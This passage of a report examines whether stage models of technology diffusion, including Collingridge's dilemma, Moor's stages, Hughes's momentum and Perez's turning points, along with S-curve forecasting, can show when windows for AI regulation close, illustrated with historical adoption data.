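# Can technology diffusion stage models tell us when AI governance windows close?

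## What the stage models say about regulation

A stage model of technology diffusion is a theory that a technology passes through a fixed order of phases as it spreads. Typically, a few laboratories and enthusiasts have it first, at great expense. Then prices fall and ordinary people and firms adopt it, until most of a society depends on it in some way. Philosophers, historians and economists have all built such models, for different purposes. Writers on public policy tend to use them to argue that a government that wants to influence a technology must act before some phase ends, because the technology is easy to shape while few people use it and hard to shape once nearly everyone does.

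That argument is common in debates about AI. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in work on systems beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, so that policymakers could catch up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote that governments could still regulate the new tools but had to move fast. *How the State Built This AI Moment* (2023), an essay by Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm in The New Atlantis, cites both examples and argues against this way of thinking.

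Knowing that a technology has just entered its phase of rapid growth would tell a government how long it has left to act if two conditions held. First, someone would have to be able to identify the stage while it was happening. This is hard because an adoption curve, which plots the share of people, households or firms using a technology over time, shows its full shape only afterwards. Second, the stage would have to determine how much control remained, and the main models differ on how much does.

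A lever is a specific action a government can take on a technology, such as setting a design standard or suspending a product. Regulatory leverage is how much a lever changes the technology or its use, and with how much expense and difficulty. The governance window for a lever is the period in which it still works with no more expense and difficulty than the government will accept. Each lever has its own window, so a single technology can have many windows, and one may close years before another opens.

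### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The best-known statement of the problem is David Collingridge's dilemma of control, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

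It helps to write this as an inequality, though Collingridge did not. Let *p* be the probability a government gives to a technology's doing some harm, *H* the cost of that harm if nobody acts, and *C* the cost of pulling a lever that would prevent it. The lever is worth pulling when

*p* × *H* > *C*.

Early on, *C* is small, but either *p* is small too or the government has no estimate of it that it could defend in public. Later, *p* climbs towards 1, but *C* has also climbed. If the cost of control rises faster than knowledge, the government may never have a strong enough case while control is still cheap enough to act on it. If knowledge arrives soon enough, there is a window that opens when *p* × *H* exceeds *C* and closes if *C* later exceeds *p* × *H*.

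Written this way, the dilemma omits two things that matter for inferring a deadline. First, *H* usually grows with use as well. If a harm falls on each user, a hundred times as many users means a hundred times as much harm, so late action can be more worthwhile even though it costs more. Second, *C* depends heavily on the measure chosen. If a hypothetical country has 10 million devices in use, buys another million each year, and could make each one safe for $20, a standard for new devices costs $20 million a year, while a recall of every device in use costs $200 million. The standard's annual cost depends on yearly sales, and the recall's cost depends on the total number of devices in use. These costs can move in opposite directions late in a technology's life, when sales have levelled off and the number of devices in use is at its largest.

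Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, divided the dilemma into three assumptions, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act. They also noted that Collingridge was not very specific about what he meant by "early" and "late". This hardly mattered for his purposes, but a government that wants a date needs to know whether control becomes difficult when 5% of households have the technology or when 80% do, and the dilemma doesn't specify this.

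Collingridge meant the dilemma as a reason to prefer technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and fix cheaply, not as advice to hurry. He called such choices corrigible and proposed making them instead of trying to foresee the harms. Genus and Stirling found that later scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this proposal. Collingridge defined "control cost" as the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be wrong. He argued that where nobody knows the control cost in advance, a society should favour options with low fixed costs, because it will lose less if it has to abandon them. A system of many small units leaves more options open than a few very large ones that need specialised infrastructure, and Collingridge accepted that it would lose some economies of scale.

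His warning signs for an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, high capital needs and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Planners who fear a shortage of electricity assume high growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand grows, and the forecast looks right. Throughout, building smaller plants or using less electricity seems riskier.

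If Collingridge was right about this, the length of a governance window depends partly on choices people make when they build the technology. A government that insists early on an off switch, a spare supplier or a short contract makes the technology easier to control later, even though these steps don't control it themselves. Liebert and Schmidt objected that his criteria, taken seriously, might stop anyone from developing new technologies at all. The objection has some force against applying the criteria strictly, since almost any large invention fails one of them, but less against the weaker advice to make some sacrifice for reversibility when the choice exists.

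### Moor's three stages, and an inference people draw from them

Collingridge distinguished only between early and late in a technology's development. The philosopher James Moor divided a technological revolution into three stages, introduction, permeation and power, in *Why We Need Better Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (Moor 2009, first published in 2005). He was writing for ethicists at a time when genetic technology, nanotechnology and neurotechnology seemed about to follow computing into daily life. The philosopher Philip Brey later argued that Moor's model leaves out the period before any application exists. In *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT* (Brey 2012), he added a research and development stage before Moor's three. The table gives the markers of all four stages.

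| Stage | Users | Cost | Devices | Integration into society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development (Brey's addition) | None outside research | No product to price | Basic techniques; no applications yet | None |
| Introduction | Few | High | A few, which people often see as curiosities or playthings | Minor |
| Permeation | Growing | Falling | More conventional and standardised | Moderate |
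| Power | Many | Low | Readily available and firmly established | Large; many people feel the effects directly or indirectly |

Brey's examples from 2012 help locate the boundary between research and introduction. Nanometre-scale machines were still in research, since nobody had made one. Tissue engineering, the growing of artificial tissue to repair the body, was just entering introduction. The later boundaries are less precise. Moor describes markers for the permeation and power stages but doesn't specify what share of adoption begins either one. A product can also meet some of his markers and not others, as when it becomes standard and cheap but few people want it.

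Moor drew one general conclusion, which he called Moor's law, a play on Moore's law about computer chips: "As technological revolutions increase their social impact, ethical problems increase." When a technology has few users, few kinds of device and few uses, it creates few new situations to worry about. As all three multiply, more cases arise for which no one has a rule. Moor therefore wanted ethicists to study a technology while it was still developing, and to keep studying it afterwards.

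This law describes how many problems there are and doesn't address how much power anyone has to solve them. Readers who use Moor's stages to argue that regulators lose control at permeation have added claims from Brey and Collingridge. Brey wrote that a technology becomes established, and "entrenched in society", as it moves into the permeation and power stages, and that if ethicists wait until it has fully developed, steering it will be much more costly and difficult. Collingridge held that entrenchment makes control expensive. Together, the three seem to imply that control becomes expensive once permeation begins.

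The inference is reasonable, but it is weaker than it looks. Brey was sorting technologies into emerging and established ones for ethical analysis, and his remark about entrenchment is closer to a definition than to a finding. Also, "more costly" does not mean "lost". Entrenched technologies can still be regulated. Brey (2017) lists cars, satellites, antibiotics, radio and nuclear technology among them, and governments regulate all five, some very tightly. In many countries, a person needs a prescription for an antibiotic, and a company needs a licence to run a reactor.

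The early ignorance that Collingridge described is not total either. Brey distinguished harms that people can only guess at from harms inherent in a technology. Engineers knew early on, without having seen a commercial plant, that any form of nuclear power would leave radioactive waste. For a harm like that, *p* is high from the start, so ignorance does not excuse a government that fails to act early.

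### What makes a technology hard to change

The inference from Moor's stages depends on entrenchment rising with adoption. Entrenchment is the growth of investment, habits, infrastructure and organised interests that makes a technology hard to change, and these do not all grow on the same schedule.

Most accounts put sunk costs first. The owner of a factory, pipeline or cable network cannot recover its cost by selling it, so will keep using it as long as revenue covers running costs, and will fight a rule that makes it worthless. Economists add increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Pearson (2016), a conference presentation on energy systems, summarises the economist Brian Arthur's four sources of this effect: large scale lowers the cost of each unit, makers and users learn by practice, expectations and related products adapt to the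 leading design, and each user gains from the presence of others, as with telephones (network effects). Together these can lock a society into a design after the reasons for choosing it have gone, as in the standard example of the QWERTY keyboard.

Habits and careers matter too. The Society Pages, a social science website, describes people investing "materially in factories and emotionally in careers". An engineer who has spent twenty years on one kind of engine has a stake in it that doesn't appear on a balance sheet. People with such interests form trade associations, professional bodies and unions, and users sometimes form voting blocs.

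The historian of technology Thomas Hughes grouped these forces under the term technological momentum. His *Networks of Power* (1983) covers the spread of electric power in Western societies from 1880 to 1930. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) describes how he traced electrification from the inventions of the 1880s to the organisations that Edison and other "systems builders" created to make them work. Hughes drew on this history to build a stage model of large technical systems. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) lists its phases as invention and development, transfer to new places, growth, momentum, and finally a regional style that reflects local law and geography. The phases overlap and do not always come in order. Hughes used "momentum" to mean that a mass of machines, firms, agencies,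 schools and professional societies acquires "a perceptible rate of growth or velocity" and keeps moving in the same direction.

The car is an example of this. The essay *Momentum*, on what Hughes's theory means for developing countries such as China, points out that private motoring in the United States led to distant suburbs and the dismantling of public transport. After that, households could not simply go back to the trolley, because the dense cities that had made it practical no longer existed.

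So far this supports the inference from Moor's stages, since network effects and habits grow with each new user. But capital and organised interests can build up long before the public adopts a technology, as Collingridge's own cases show. The space shuttle had one operator and a handful of vehicles, so by Moor's count of users it never left the introduction stage, yet Collingridge judged it highly inflexible. A big reactor programme can commit a state for decades before it supplies power to many homes. Conversely, millions of people may use a free service that they could leave in an afternoon. Adoption share is a useful proxy for entrenchment where the technology consists of many cheap, separately owned devices, but a poor one where a few firms hold most of the capital.

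Systems can also lose momentum. Hughes thought it took something on the scale of a war to break it, but Sovacool and colleagues cite other work, including some on electric utilities, in which social and regulatory movements combined with technical change to alter a system's course. They extend Hughes's model beyond its last phase, arguing that mature systems go through reconfiguration, then contestation, when others challenge the people in control, and eventually decline. Electric streetcars in the United States and coal in Britain both declined despite having every source of entrenchment listed above. A window for regulation may therefore reopen, but no one has set out a timetable for when.

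### Perez and the turning point

The economist Carlota Perez built a stage model that leads to quite different advice. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) she argued that capitalism has gone through five technological revolutions since the 1770s, each taking roughly half a century to spread. They began with mechanised cotton-spinning and canals, then steam and railways, then steel and electricity, then oil, the car and mass production, and then computing and telecommunications. (She has since placed AI inside the computing revolution, which bears on how her model applies to it.)

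Each revolution has an installation period and a deployment period, each with two phases. Installation begins with what Perez called irruption, when new products appear in an economy still organised around the old ones. In the next phase, frenzy, investors pour money into the new industries, build more infrastructure than anyone can yet use, and persuade governments to leave them alone. Fortunes and inequality both grow. A financial crash usually ends the frenzy, and deployment follows. In its first phase, synergy, the technology spreads through the whole economy under new rules, and the gains are broader. In the last phase, maturity, markets fill up, profits shrink and investors start looking for new places to put their money.

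Perez placed most of the politics at the turning point between the two halves. She argued that during the frenzy the old institutions no longer fit the economy, but those who profit from the boom have no reason to change them and enough influence to prevent it. The crash weakens that influence. Recession and public anger make reform possible, and governments rebuild the institutions with rules for finance, labour law, and public spending that creates demand for the new industries. For the age of mass production, she dated the American turning point from 1929 to 1943, a period that includes the New Deal's banking laws and social insurance. On this account, the best time to regulate is the middle of diffusion, when the technology has spread far enough for people to understand it and the pattern of its later use is still open.

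Perez's evidence consists of five cases whose boundaries she drew herself, already knowing the outcomes. Her turning points range from about two years in the 1890s to fourteen for the United States after 1929. They are also hard to recognize as they happen. Her 2002 book placed the turning point of the computing revolution at the crash of 2001, but after the financial crisis of 2008 she came to treat the two crashes as parts of one long turning point. Since Perez had to revise her dating of a turning point she was living through, a finance ministry is unlikely to date one more accurately in advance.

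Even so, Perez's account conflicts with the inference drawn from Moor, Brey and Collingridge. If control declines from permeation onwards, governments should regulate a technology most successfully while few people use it, and each later attempt should achieve less or cost more. If Perez is right, attempts during the early boom should mostly fail for lack of political support, and successes should cluster after a crisis, when the technology is already common. In the middle of a boom, the first view therefore implies that a government must act now, while Perez's implies that its chance has not yet come.

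Part of the conflict disappears because Collingridge wrote about how difficult a technology is to control, while Perez wrote about when governments become willing to act. A window, as defined above, depends on both. A lever can become harder to use throughout the boom, and the window can still open after the crash because voters will then accept greater burdens. The two also worked at different scales. Collingridge studied particular technologies, down to the size of a power station, while Perez studied the institutions of whole economies, and bank regulation is not a lever on the design of a car. Fixing a design early and rebuilding the banking system late could therefore both be sound policy. The conflict remains for rules about a particular technology that have effects across the economy, because governments need both technical feasibility and political nerve to make them. Most AI legislation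 would fall into this category.

### The objection that law does not lag

Doezema and Frahm, in their New Atlantis essay, reject the picture this report has used so far, in which technology moves and government chases it. Writers on technology policy often call this the pacing problem. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, calls it the law-lag narrative, and Doezema and Frahm trace it back at least to the economist Thorstein Veblen in the early twentieth century. Governments actively promoted AI. Canada and France had national strategies by the late 2010s that aimed to spread the technology as well as study it, and Britain gave tax breaks to AI firms. In May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes. Even the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act had a stated aim of giving people the confidence to embrace AI. On this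 view, the law was ahead of the technology all along, and talk of catching up spares officials from defending the choices they made.

Hughes (1991) had made a broader case of the same kind in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, which attacked technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts. His evidence was London's electricity supply. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single consolidated system with large stations and low costs, while Greater London had 65 electrical utilities running 70 generating stations, with 49 types of supply system and 10 different frequencies. The difference came from legislation rather than from worse engineers. Parliament had been legislating on electricity since 1882, and its laws kept supply within the boundaries of parishes and other local authorities so that local government could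 go on regulating it. In an American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes also pointed to small-town councils in Victorian England that held up electrification for years. He concluded that people can tame technology if they pay attention to its history.

The objection succeeds against the crude version of the window argument, in which a technology matures on its own and the state either acts in time or does not. It also shows that the state has more ways to influence a technology. Grants, tax breaks and government contracts shape a technology in the research stage, long before there is a product for a regulator to inspect, and a rule that reassures buyers may speed adoption.

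Rejecting technological determinism does not rule out entrenchment. The account of momentum does not require technology to develop by itself. Investors, employees, commuters and ministries entrench it, and a government that has subsidised an industry also stands to lose if that industry shrinks. Hughes, who coined the term "momentum", himself rejected determinism. Sovacool and colleagues describe large technical systems as exerting a "soft determinism", meaning that they constrain what people can do without dictating it. It is consistent to hold that people made every choice along the way and that the early choices made later ones harder.

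The belief that a governance window is closing can affect what legislatures do, even if it is wrong. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". A legislature that thinks the window has closed will not try to regulate, and one that thinks it has six months left may pass a bad law. Both risks are reasons to check claims about closing windows against cases before relying on them.

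### A test for each lever

None of these papers provides a way to check this, so the following sections use a deliberately simple test devised for this report. For each measure a government took or attempted, they record four things: the share of people, households or firms using the technology at the time; whether the technology or its use changed as intended; what the change cost and who paid; and whether anyone later reversed it.

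London's electricity supply shows why a comparison of past rules should include their cost and any later reversal, as well as their timing and success. In 1882, when almost nobody had electric light, Parliament confined suppliers to local boundaries. The rule worked in the sense that supply stayed local for decades, but it left Londoners with high prices, and they used little electricity compared with people in large American and German cities. In 1926, when electricity was well past its introduction stage, Parliament created a Central Electricity Board to build a national grid and bring the country to a common frequency. A table of only timing and success would count the 1882 rule as a success for early action. With cost and reversal added, the rule looks more like a warning about acting before anyone understands the technology, and the 1926 law looks like a late intervention that reorganised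 an entrenched system.

If the inference from Moor's stages is sound, the cases should show success becoming rarer or harder to achieve as adoption rises. If Perez is right, successes should cluster in the middle, after a crash or a scandal. Or adoption share may explain little, and the type of lever more. A government would then learn more by asking who would have to change, and how many of them there are, than by asking what stage the technology has reached.

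The cases are cars, the internet, social media and smartphones, a small, hand-picked sample of famous technologies that all spread. The sample leaves out technologies that a government suppressed in their first years, or that a town council kept out until a rival replaced them, which would be some of the strongest possible evidence that early control works. Three of the four cases overlap heavily, since people reach social media over the internet and mostly on a phone, so the sample is smaller than it looks. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and Europe. The records cover measures that someone tried, and contain little about the rules that officials considered but dropped because they thought it was too early or too late. Four such histories can refute a universal claim, but they cannot establish a general law or yield a probability. One inexpensive and lasting success at very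 high adoption is enough to show that control does not always end at permeation.

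## Reading a technology's stage from its adoption curve

A government that wants to know what stage a technology has reached will usually start with a chart of how many people use it. It also has to guess where the curve will end, because ownership by 16% of households is early if adoption will eventually reach 100%, but late if it will level off at 20%.

The most familiar labels come from the sociologist Everett Rogers, who sorted people in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) by how early they adopt something new: innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (the next 13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (the last 16%). *Why, when, and how fast innovations are adopted* (2012) explains that Rogers assumed adoption times follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), whose running total is an S-shaped curve. He got the percentages by drawing the boundaries between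 groups at the average adoption time and at one or two standard deviations from it.

The groups are therefore shares of everyone who will ever adopt, and nobody can calculate the average until most of those people have adopted. If every household eventually buys a device, the household that brings ownership to 16% is the last of the early adopters. If only 30% of households ever buy one, that same household belongs to the late majority.

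### Two equations for the S-curve

Analysts who want to extend an unfinished curve usually fit one of two equations to it. The simpler is the logistic curve:

*share* = *K* / (1 + exp(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *t* is time in years and *K* is the ceiling, or saturation level, at which the curve flattens. The midpoint *t*₀ is when adoption reaches half of *K* and is rising fastest. The growth rate *r* sets how steep the curve is. While adoption is far below *K*, it multiplies by about exp(*r*) each year.

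The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the other in 1969, and it includes a reason for the shape:

d*N*/d*t* = (*p* + *qN*/*M*)(*M* − *N*)

*N* is the number of people who have adopted by time *t*, d*N*/d*t* is the rate of new adoption, and *M* is the number who will eventually adopt. The remaining *M* − *N* people each adopt at a rate with two parts. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, covers adoption that happens regardless of what others do (it is unrelated to the probability of harm, also called *p* earlier). The coefficient of imitation, *q*, covers the influence of existing adopters, so its effect grows with *N*/*M*.

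Multiplying out the right-hand side gives *pM* + (*q* − *p*)*N* − *qN*²/*M*, which is largest when *N* = *M*(*q* − *p*)/2*q*. Textbooks often illustrate the model with *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38, and the marketing course notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* put the average *q* between 0.38 and 0.53. With the textbook values, new adoptions peak when 0.35/0.76, or 46%, of the eventual adopters have joined. The peak comes ln(*q*/*p*)/(*p* + *q*) = 2.54/0.41 ≈ 6.2 years after launch.

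In the formula, the date of the peak depends only on *p* and *q*, so an analyst who knew both could predict it without knowing *M*, the number of people who would eventually adopt. In practice, analysts have to estimate all three from the same few years of data.

### Why early data leave the ceiling open

Suppose 1% of households own a device in year 0 and *r* is 0.8, so ownership slightly more than doubles each year at first. The first two rows below show logistic growth toward ceilings of 100% and 30%. The third row uses the 30% ceiling with a slightly higher *r*.

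| Ceiling and growth rate | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, *r* = 0.8 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 4.8% | 10.0% | 19.9% | 35.5% |
| 30%, *r* = 0.8 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% | 8.3% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 30%, *r* = 0.85 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 15.2% | 21.2% |

In year 2, adoption differs by 0.4 percentage points between a technology that everyone will eventually own and one that most people never will. The gap is small because the logistic growth rate at any moment is *r* × (1 − *share*/*K*). At 2% adoption, the term in brackets is 0.98 for a ceiling (*K*) of 100% and 0.93 for a ceiling of 30%, so the ceiling hardly slows growth until adoption reaches a good fraction of it. An analyst doesn't know *r* in advance either, and a small change in *r* removes even the 0.4-point gap, as the third row shows.

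Surveys cannot measure differences that small. A Pew Research Center poll of 5,022 American adults had a margin of error of 1.9 points (McClain and Bishop, 2026, *What we know about internet use, smartphone ownership and digital divides*). That margin is for shares near 50%. For a share near 5%, it would be about 0.8 points, which is still twice the gap in year 2. If *r* is also unknown, the two ceilings cannot be told apart until around year 4, when the technology with the lower ceiling has already passed its midpoint.

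Real adoption data can also stall for months or years and then rise again. In McClain and Bishop's figures, smartphone ownership was 46% in April 2012 and 45% in December, and it stayed between 43% and 46% in the months between. Someone fitting a curve that December would have had good reason to think adoption was near its peak, but ownership had reached 56% by May 2013 and 91% by 2024. Home broadband stalled for longer. It was at 62% of adults in April 2009 and 60% in May 2011, then rose to 80% by 2023.

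### How far the forecasts miss

These errors usually make the estimated number of eventual adopters (*M*) too low and *q* too high. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations and then added later observations. Each 10% rise in observed adoption came with a rise of about 5% in the estimate of *M* and a fall of about 10% in *q*. Even in simulations where the Bass model was exactly true, the standard fitting method could underestimate *M* by 20% and overestimate *q* by 30%. An official relying on such a fit would believe the technology was spreading faster and was closer to saturation than it was.

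Theodore Modis, who estimated that he had fitted 15,000 to 20,000 logistic curves, also noticed that fits tend to put the ceiling too low. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) draws on 40,000 simulated fits to quantify the uncertainty. If the data cover half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the forecast ceiling is accurate to within 20%, at 95% confidence. With a fitted ceiling of 80% of households, the true ceiling could then be anywhere from 64% to 96%. Modis corrected for the low bias when forecasting the number of American Nobel laureates, but the forecast was still 18% too low ten years later. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, reports the view that no estimate of the final level is trustworthy before the curve's midpoint.

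Residential solar power offers two recent examples. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted a Bass model early in adoption and used it to predict later quarters. The Bass predictions were off by 47% on average. A model of how households weigh buying now against waiting was off by 16%, so later adoption was partly predictable, but the aggregate curve predicted it poorly. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) removed the most recent months of data one by one and refitted a logistic curve each time. The estimates stabilized only when the data extended past the peak in new installations. The paper also reports that its bias was in the opposite direction from that found in earlier work, so forecasters cannot correct for it by adding 20% to every estimated ceiling.

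Better statistics can remove only part of this error. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) studies an ideal observer who sees every adoption and knows that the Bass model is correct. It proves that no unbiased method can learn *M* until the number of adopters is on the order of *M* to the power of two-thirds. When imitation drives nearly all adoption, that moment comes two-thirds of the way to the peak, and it comes sooner when more people adopt independently.

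The theorem sets only a weak limit. For a market of 100 million people, *M* to the power of two-thirds is about 215,000, or 0.2% of the eventual total. Real observers do far worse than the ideal one. Baek and colleagues fitted a closely related epidemic model to American records of flu-like illness. Two-thirds of the way to the peak, about half of their forecasts of the peak's size were off by more than 50%, and at the peak about 40% were. When they gave the model the true size of the susceptible population, almost 90% of forecasts were within 50% by the two-thirds mark.

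One remedy is to estimate the ceiling from data on other places. Baek and colleagues did this for COVID-19, using American regions that had already passed their peak to estimate the ceiling for others. An analyst could do the same with countries that adopted a technology early, but later adopters may have a different ceiling. *The Model T* (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, 2025) found that Canadian provinces generally had only about half as many cars per person as the American states across the border.

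An adoption ceiling can also move. In 1909 cars were a luxury in the United States, and richer states had far more of them. Ford began mass-producing the Model T in 1913, and by 1922 it made up 47% of all cars in the country. It sold to people who would not otherwise have bought a car, especially in rural areas. Even a curve that fit the sales of 1909 perfectly would have put the ceiling too low, because it would have reflected only the demand for a luxury. Eli and colleagues expect that outside developments may often speed up adoption after it has begun.

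### What counts as use

Even a complete adoption curve depends on what the surveyor asked. McClain and Bishop give several measures of internet adoption in the United States in 2025. About 95% of adults used the internet at least occasionally, 90% used it daily, 78% had broadband at home and 41% were online "almost constantly". A reader could place the internet in a late stage or in the middle of its growth, depending on which measure they used.

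A technology's stage also depends on which population is measured. *Social Media Usage* (Perrin, 2015) gives Pew's figures both for all adults and for adults who use the internet. Half of internet users were on a social network in 2009, but half of all adults were not until 2011. Among people aged 18 to 29 the share was 63% in 2008, while among those over 65 it was 35% in 2015. The same websites would therefore have been at quite different stages of adoption for a law meant to protect the young and for a law on political advertising to the whole electorate.

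Counting everyone who has ever used a technology gives the highest adoption figure, because it includes people who tried it once and stopped. Counting only weekly users excludes most of them. Household ownership counts a family as one owner, so it is higher than ownership per person whenever people share. In surveys of firms, the adoption rate also depends on whether firms are weighted by size. If the largest 5% of firms employ half of all workers, and only those firms adopt a technology, the adoption rate is 5% when every firm counts equally and 50% when firms are weighted by employment.

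Dependence is the hardest to measure and the most relevant to entrenchment. McClain and Bishop count people as smartphone-dependent if they own a smartphone but have no broadband at home. By that definition, 16% of adults were dependent in 2025, up from 8% in 2013, and the share ranged from 4% in the richest households to 34% in the poorest. A rule that made smartphones much more expensive would inconvenience most of the 91% who own one, but it might cut many of the 16% off from the internet at home. The definition is narrow, since someone with broadband may still need a phone to get into a bank account.

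### Four technologies in one table

The figures below cover the United States. Those for the early internet come from Hannemyr's *The Internet as Hyperbole* (2003), which multiplies the number of connected households by average household size and so counts some people who never went online.

| Technology and measure | Early reading | Middle reading | Last reading in series | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
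| Cars per 10,000 people | Under 50 (1910) | n/a | Over 1,800 (1930) | Eli and colleagues |
| Internet, people in connected households | 0.4 million (1989) | 6.1 million (1994) | 79 million (1999) | Hannemyr |
| Home broadband, share of adults | 1% (2000) | 51% (2007) | 78% (2025) | McClain and Bishop |
| Social media, share of adults | 7% (2005) | 50% (2011) | 65% (2015) | Perrin |
| Smartphones, share of adults | 35% (2011) | 51% (January 2013) | 91% (2025) | McClain and Bishop |

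The rows use different units, so they can be compared only roughly. For cars, the motoring blog Simanaitis Says (2013) gives household figures of about 25% in 1920 and more than 50% by 1930, which fit the academic count because several people shared each car. The first social media figure is also uncertain. Pew Research Center's *65% of online adults use social networking sites* (2011) puts the share at 5% of adults in February 2005, while Perrin gives 7% for that year. Growth within the year may explain some of the difference, but the two-point difference is five times the gap between the ceilings in year 2 of the worked example.

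### Is adoption getting faster?

People who think governance windows are shrinking often argue that each technology spreads faster than the last. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, sees adoption speeding up from personal computers to the internet, mobile phones and AI. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), AI adoption after two years matched internet adoption after about five. Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* (2019) relied on a popular chart in which the car took 74 years to go from about 10% to 90% of American households, the telephone 66 and colour television 19.

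That chart, Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2026), combines figures from more than a dozen sources. The 74 years for the car also need careful interpretation. In 1910 there were fewer than 50 cars per 10,000 people, so very few households had one, but by 1930 more than half did. The car therefore went from 10% to half of households in under 20 years, and reaching the last and least willing buyers took the remaining 54 years or more. Those first 20 years probably mattered more for a government worried about entrenchment.

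The most copied evidence that technologies are spreading faster is a list of how long each medium took to reach 50 million users: 38 years for radio, 13 for television and four for the internet. Hannemyr traced it to a graph of US adoption in a May 1997 report on internet retailing by the investment bank Morgan Stanley. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce turned the graph into the sentence that people now repeat. It 
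moved the internet's starting date from about 1994 to 1993 and shortened its time from five years to four. A report for the European Commission reused the figures that October. By January 1999 *The Observer* was giving 37 years for radio, 15 for television and just over three for the web. Academics later applied *The Observer*'s numbers to the whole world, although Morgan Stanley's graph covered only the United States.

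The graph starts radio in 1922 and shows about 50 million users in 1960, which gives the 38 years. It shows about 45 million television users in 1960. Hannemyr used census and industry data to count 149 million people in homes with a radio by that year and 142 million in homes with a television. Hannemyr could not explain the discrepancy, but the bank may have counted households for the older media. The country had about 53 million households in 1960, so 50 million and 45 million would be plausible counts of homes with a radio and homes with a television. If so, the famous comparison is between homes with a radio and individual internet users.

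In Hannemyr's recount, ten years after each one's start, radio had 56 million American users, television 80 million and the internet 79 million. Only the telephone was slow, taking about 43 years to reach 50 million. The ten-year figures were roughly 45% of the population at the time for radio, 48% for television and 28% for the internet.

This recount depends on starting dates as well. Hannemyr dated the internet from 1989, when companies first sold access to the public. Starting in 1993, with the first popular web browser, makes adoption look much faster, but millions of people were already online by then, while radio had almost no users at its 1920 starting date. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that the gap between developing a household product and launching it is typically long, so adoption speed can differ greatly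 depending on whether it is measured from invention or from launch.

The list lasted partly because it was useful in arguments. A 1999 memorandum to the British House of Commons quoted it to argue that "urgent action needs to be taken now" to create large e-commerce companies. Hannemyr later complained that an article in a leading computing journal had cited the recount as proof that the internet did spread much faster than earlier media.

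Adoption has sped up in some markets, though. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (Van den Bulte, 2000) examined 31 electrical household products in the United States between 1923 and 1996. It estimated that a product that reached 5% of households in 1946 took 13.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of its own ceiling, compared with 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980. This is a better test than the popular chart because it uses one kind of product and measures each against its own ceiling. Rising purchasing power, the business cycle, demographic change and a different mix of products explained almost all of the trend, and no general acceleration remained after accounting for them.

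The mix of products probably matters a great deal for software. A new online service may spread very quickly because people who already own a phone and pay for a connection can start using it without buying anything, whereas a household in 1920 had to buy the car.

### From use to leverage

An adoption curve measures use, so we can infer leverage from it only if wider use is shown to make a particular lever harder to pull. This is plausible for the car. Eli and colleagues note that large numbers of owners probably increased political support for building roads. In 1929 Maine had 388 miles of paved road, while New Brunswick and Nova Scotia had 52 miles between them and far fewer cars per person. But good roads also encouraged people to buy cars, and the researchers could not say how much each effect contributed to the difference. A government of the time could not have judged from ownership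 figures alone how hard the car had become to restrict.

Regulation can also change the shape of the adoption curve. In 1948 American regulators stopped licensing new television stations for four years while they dealt with interference. Hannemyr counts 16 million viewers in 1950, during the freeze, and 80 million in 1955, after it ended. Anyone judging television's stage from the 1950 figure would have been looking partly at the effect of regulation already in place.

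The curve also doesn't show who supplies the technology. Suppose two devices have identical adoption curves and are each in 60% of homes. Three companies run the first from their own servers and can change how it works overnight. Four hundred manufacturers make the second, and none can alter a unit after selling it. The first device has control points, meaning firms, facilities or products through which most use passes, so that a rule applied there reaches most users. The second has none, so a government that wanted to change it would have to change the units in millions of homes.

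## Cars and city streets, 1900 to 1930

A carmaker of the 1920s could not alter a car after selling it, so a city that wanted slower cars had to persuade or punish thousands of drivers. Governments had started trying to control drivers much earlier, when there were very few of them. Britain at first came close to banning motor vehicles. Until 1896, the only ones that people could in practice use on British roads were slow, heavy traction engines, according to *How might Driver Licensing and Vehicle Registration evolve* (2022). The 1865 rules for these engines required a crew of three and a man walking at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag (Nic Raghnaill, *Locked into the car*, 2014).

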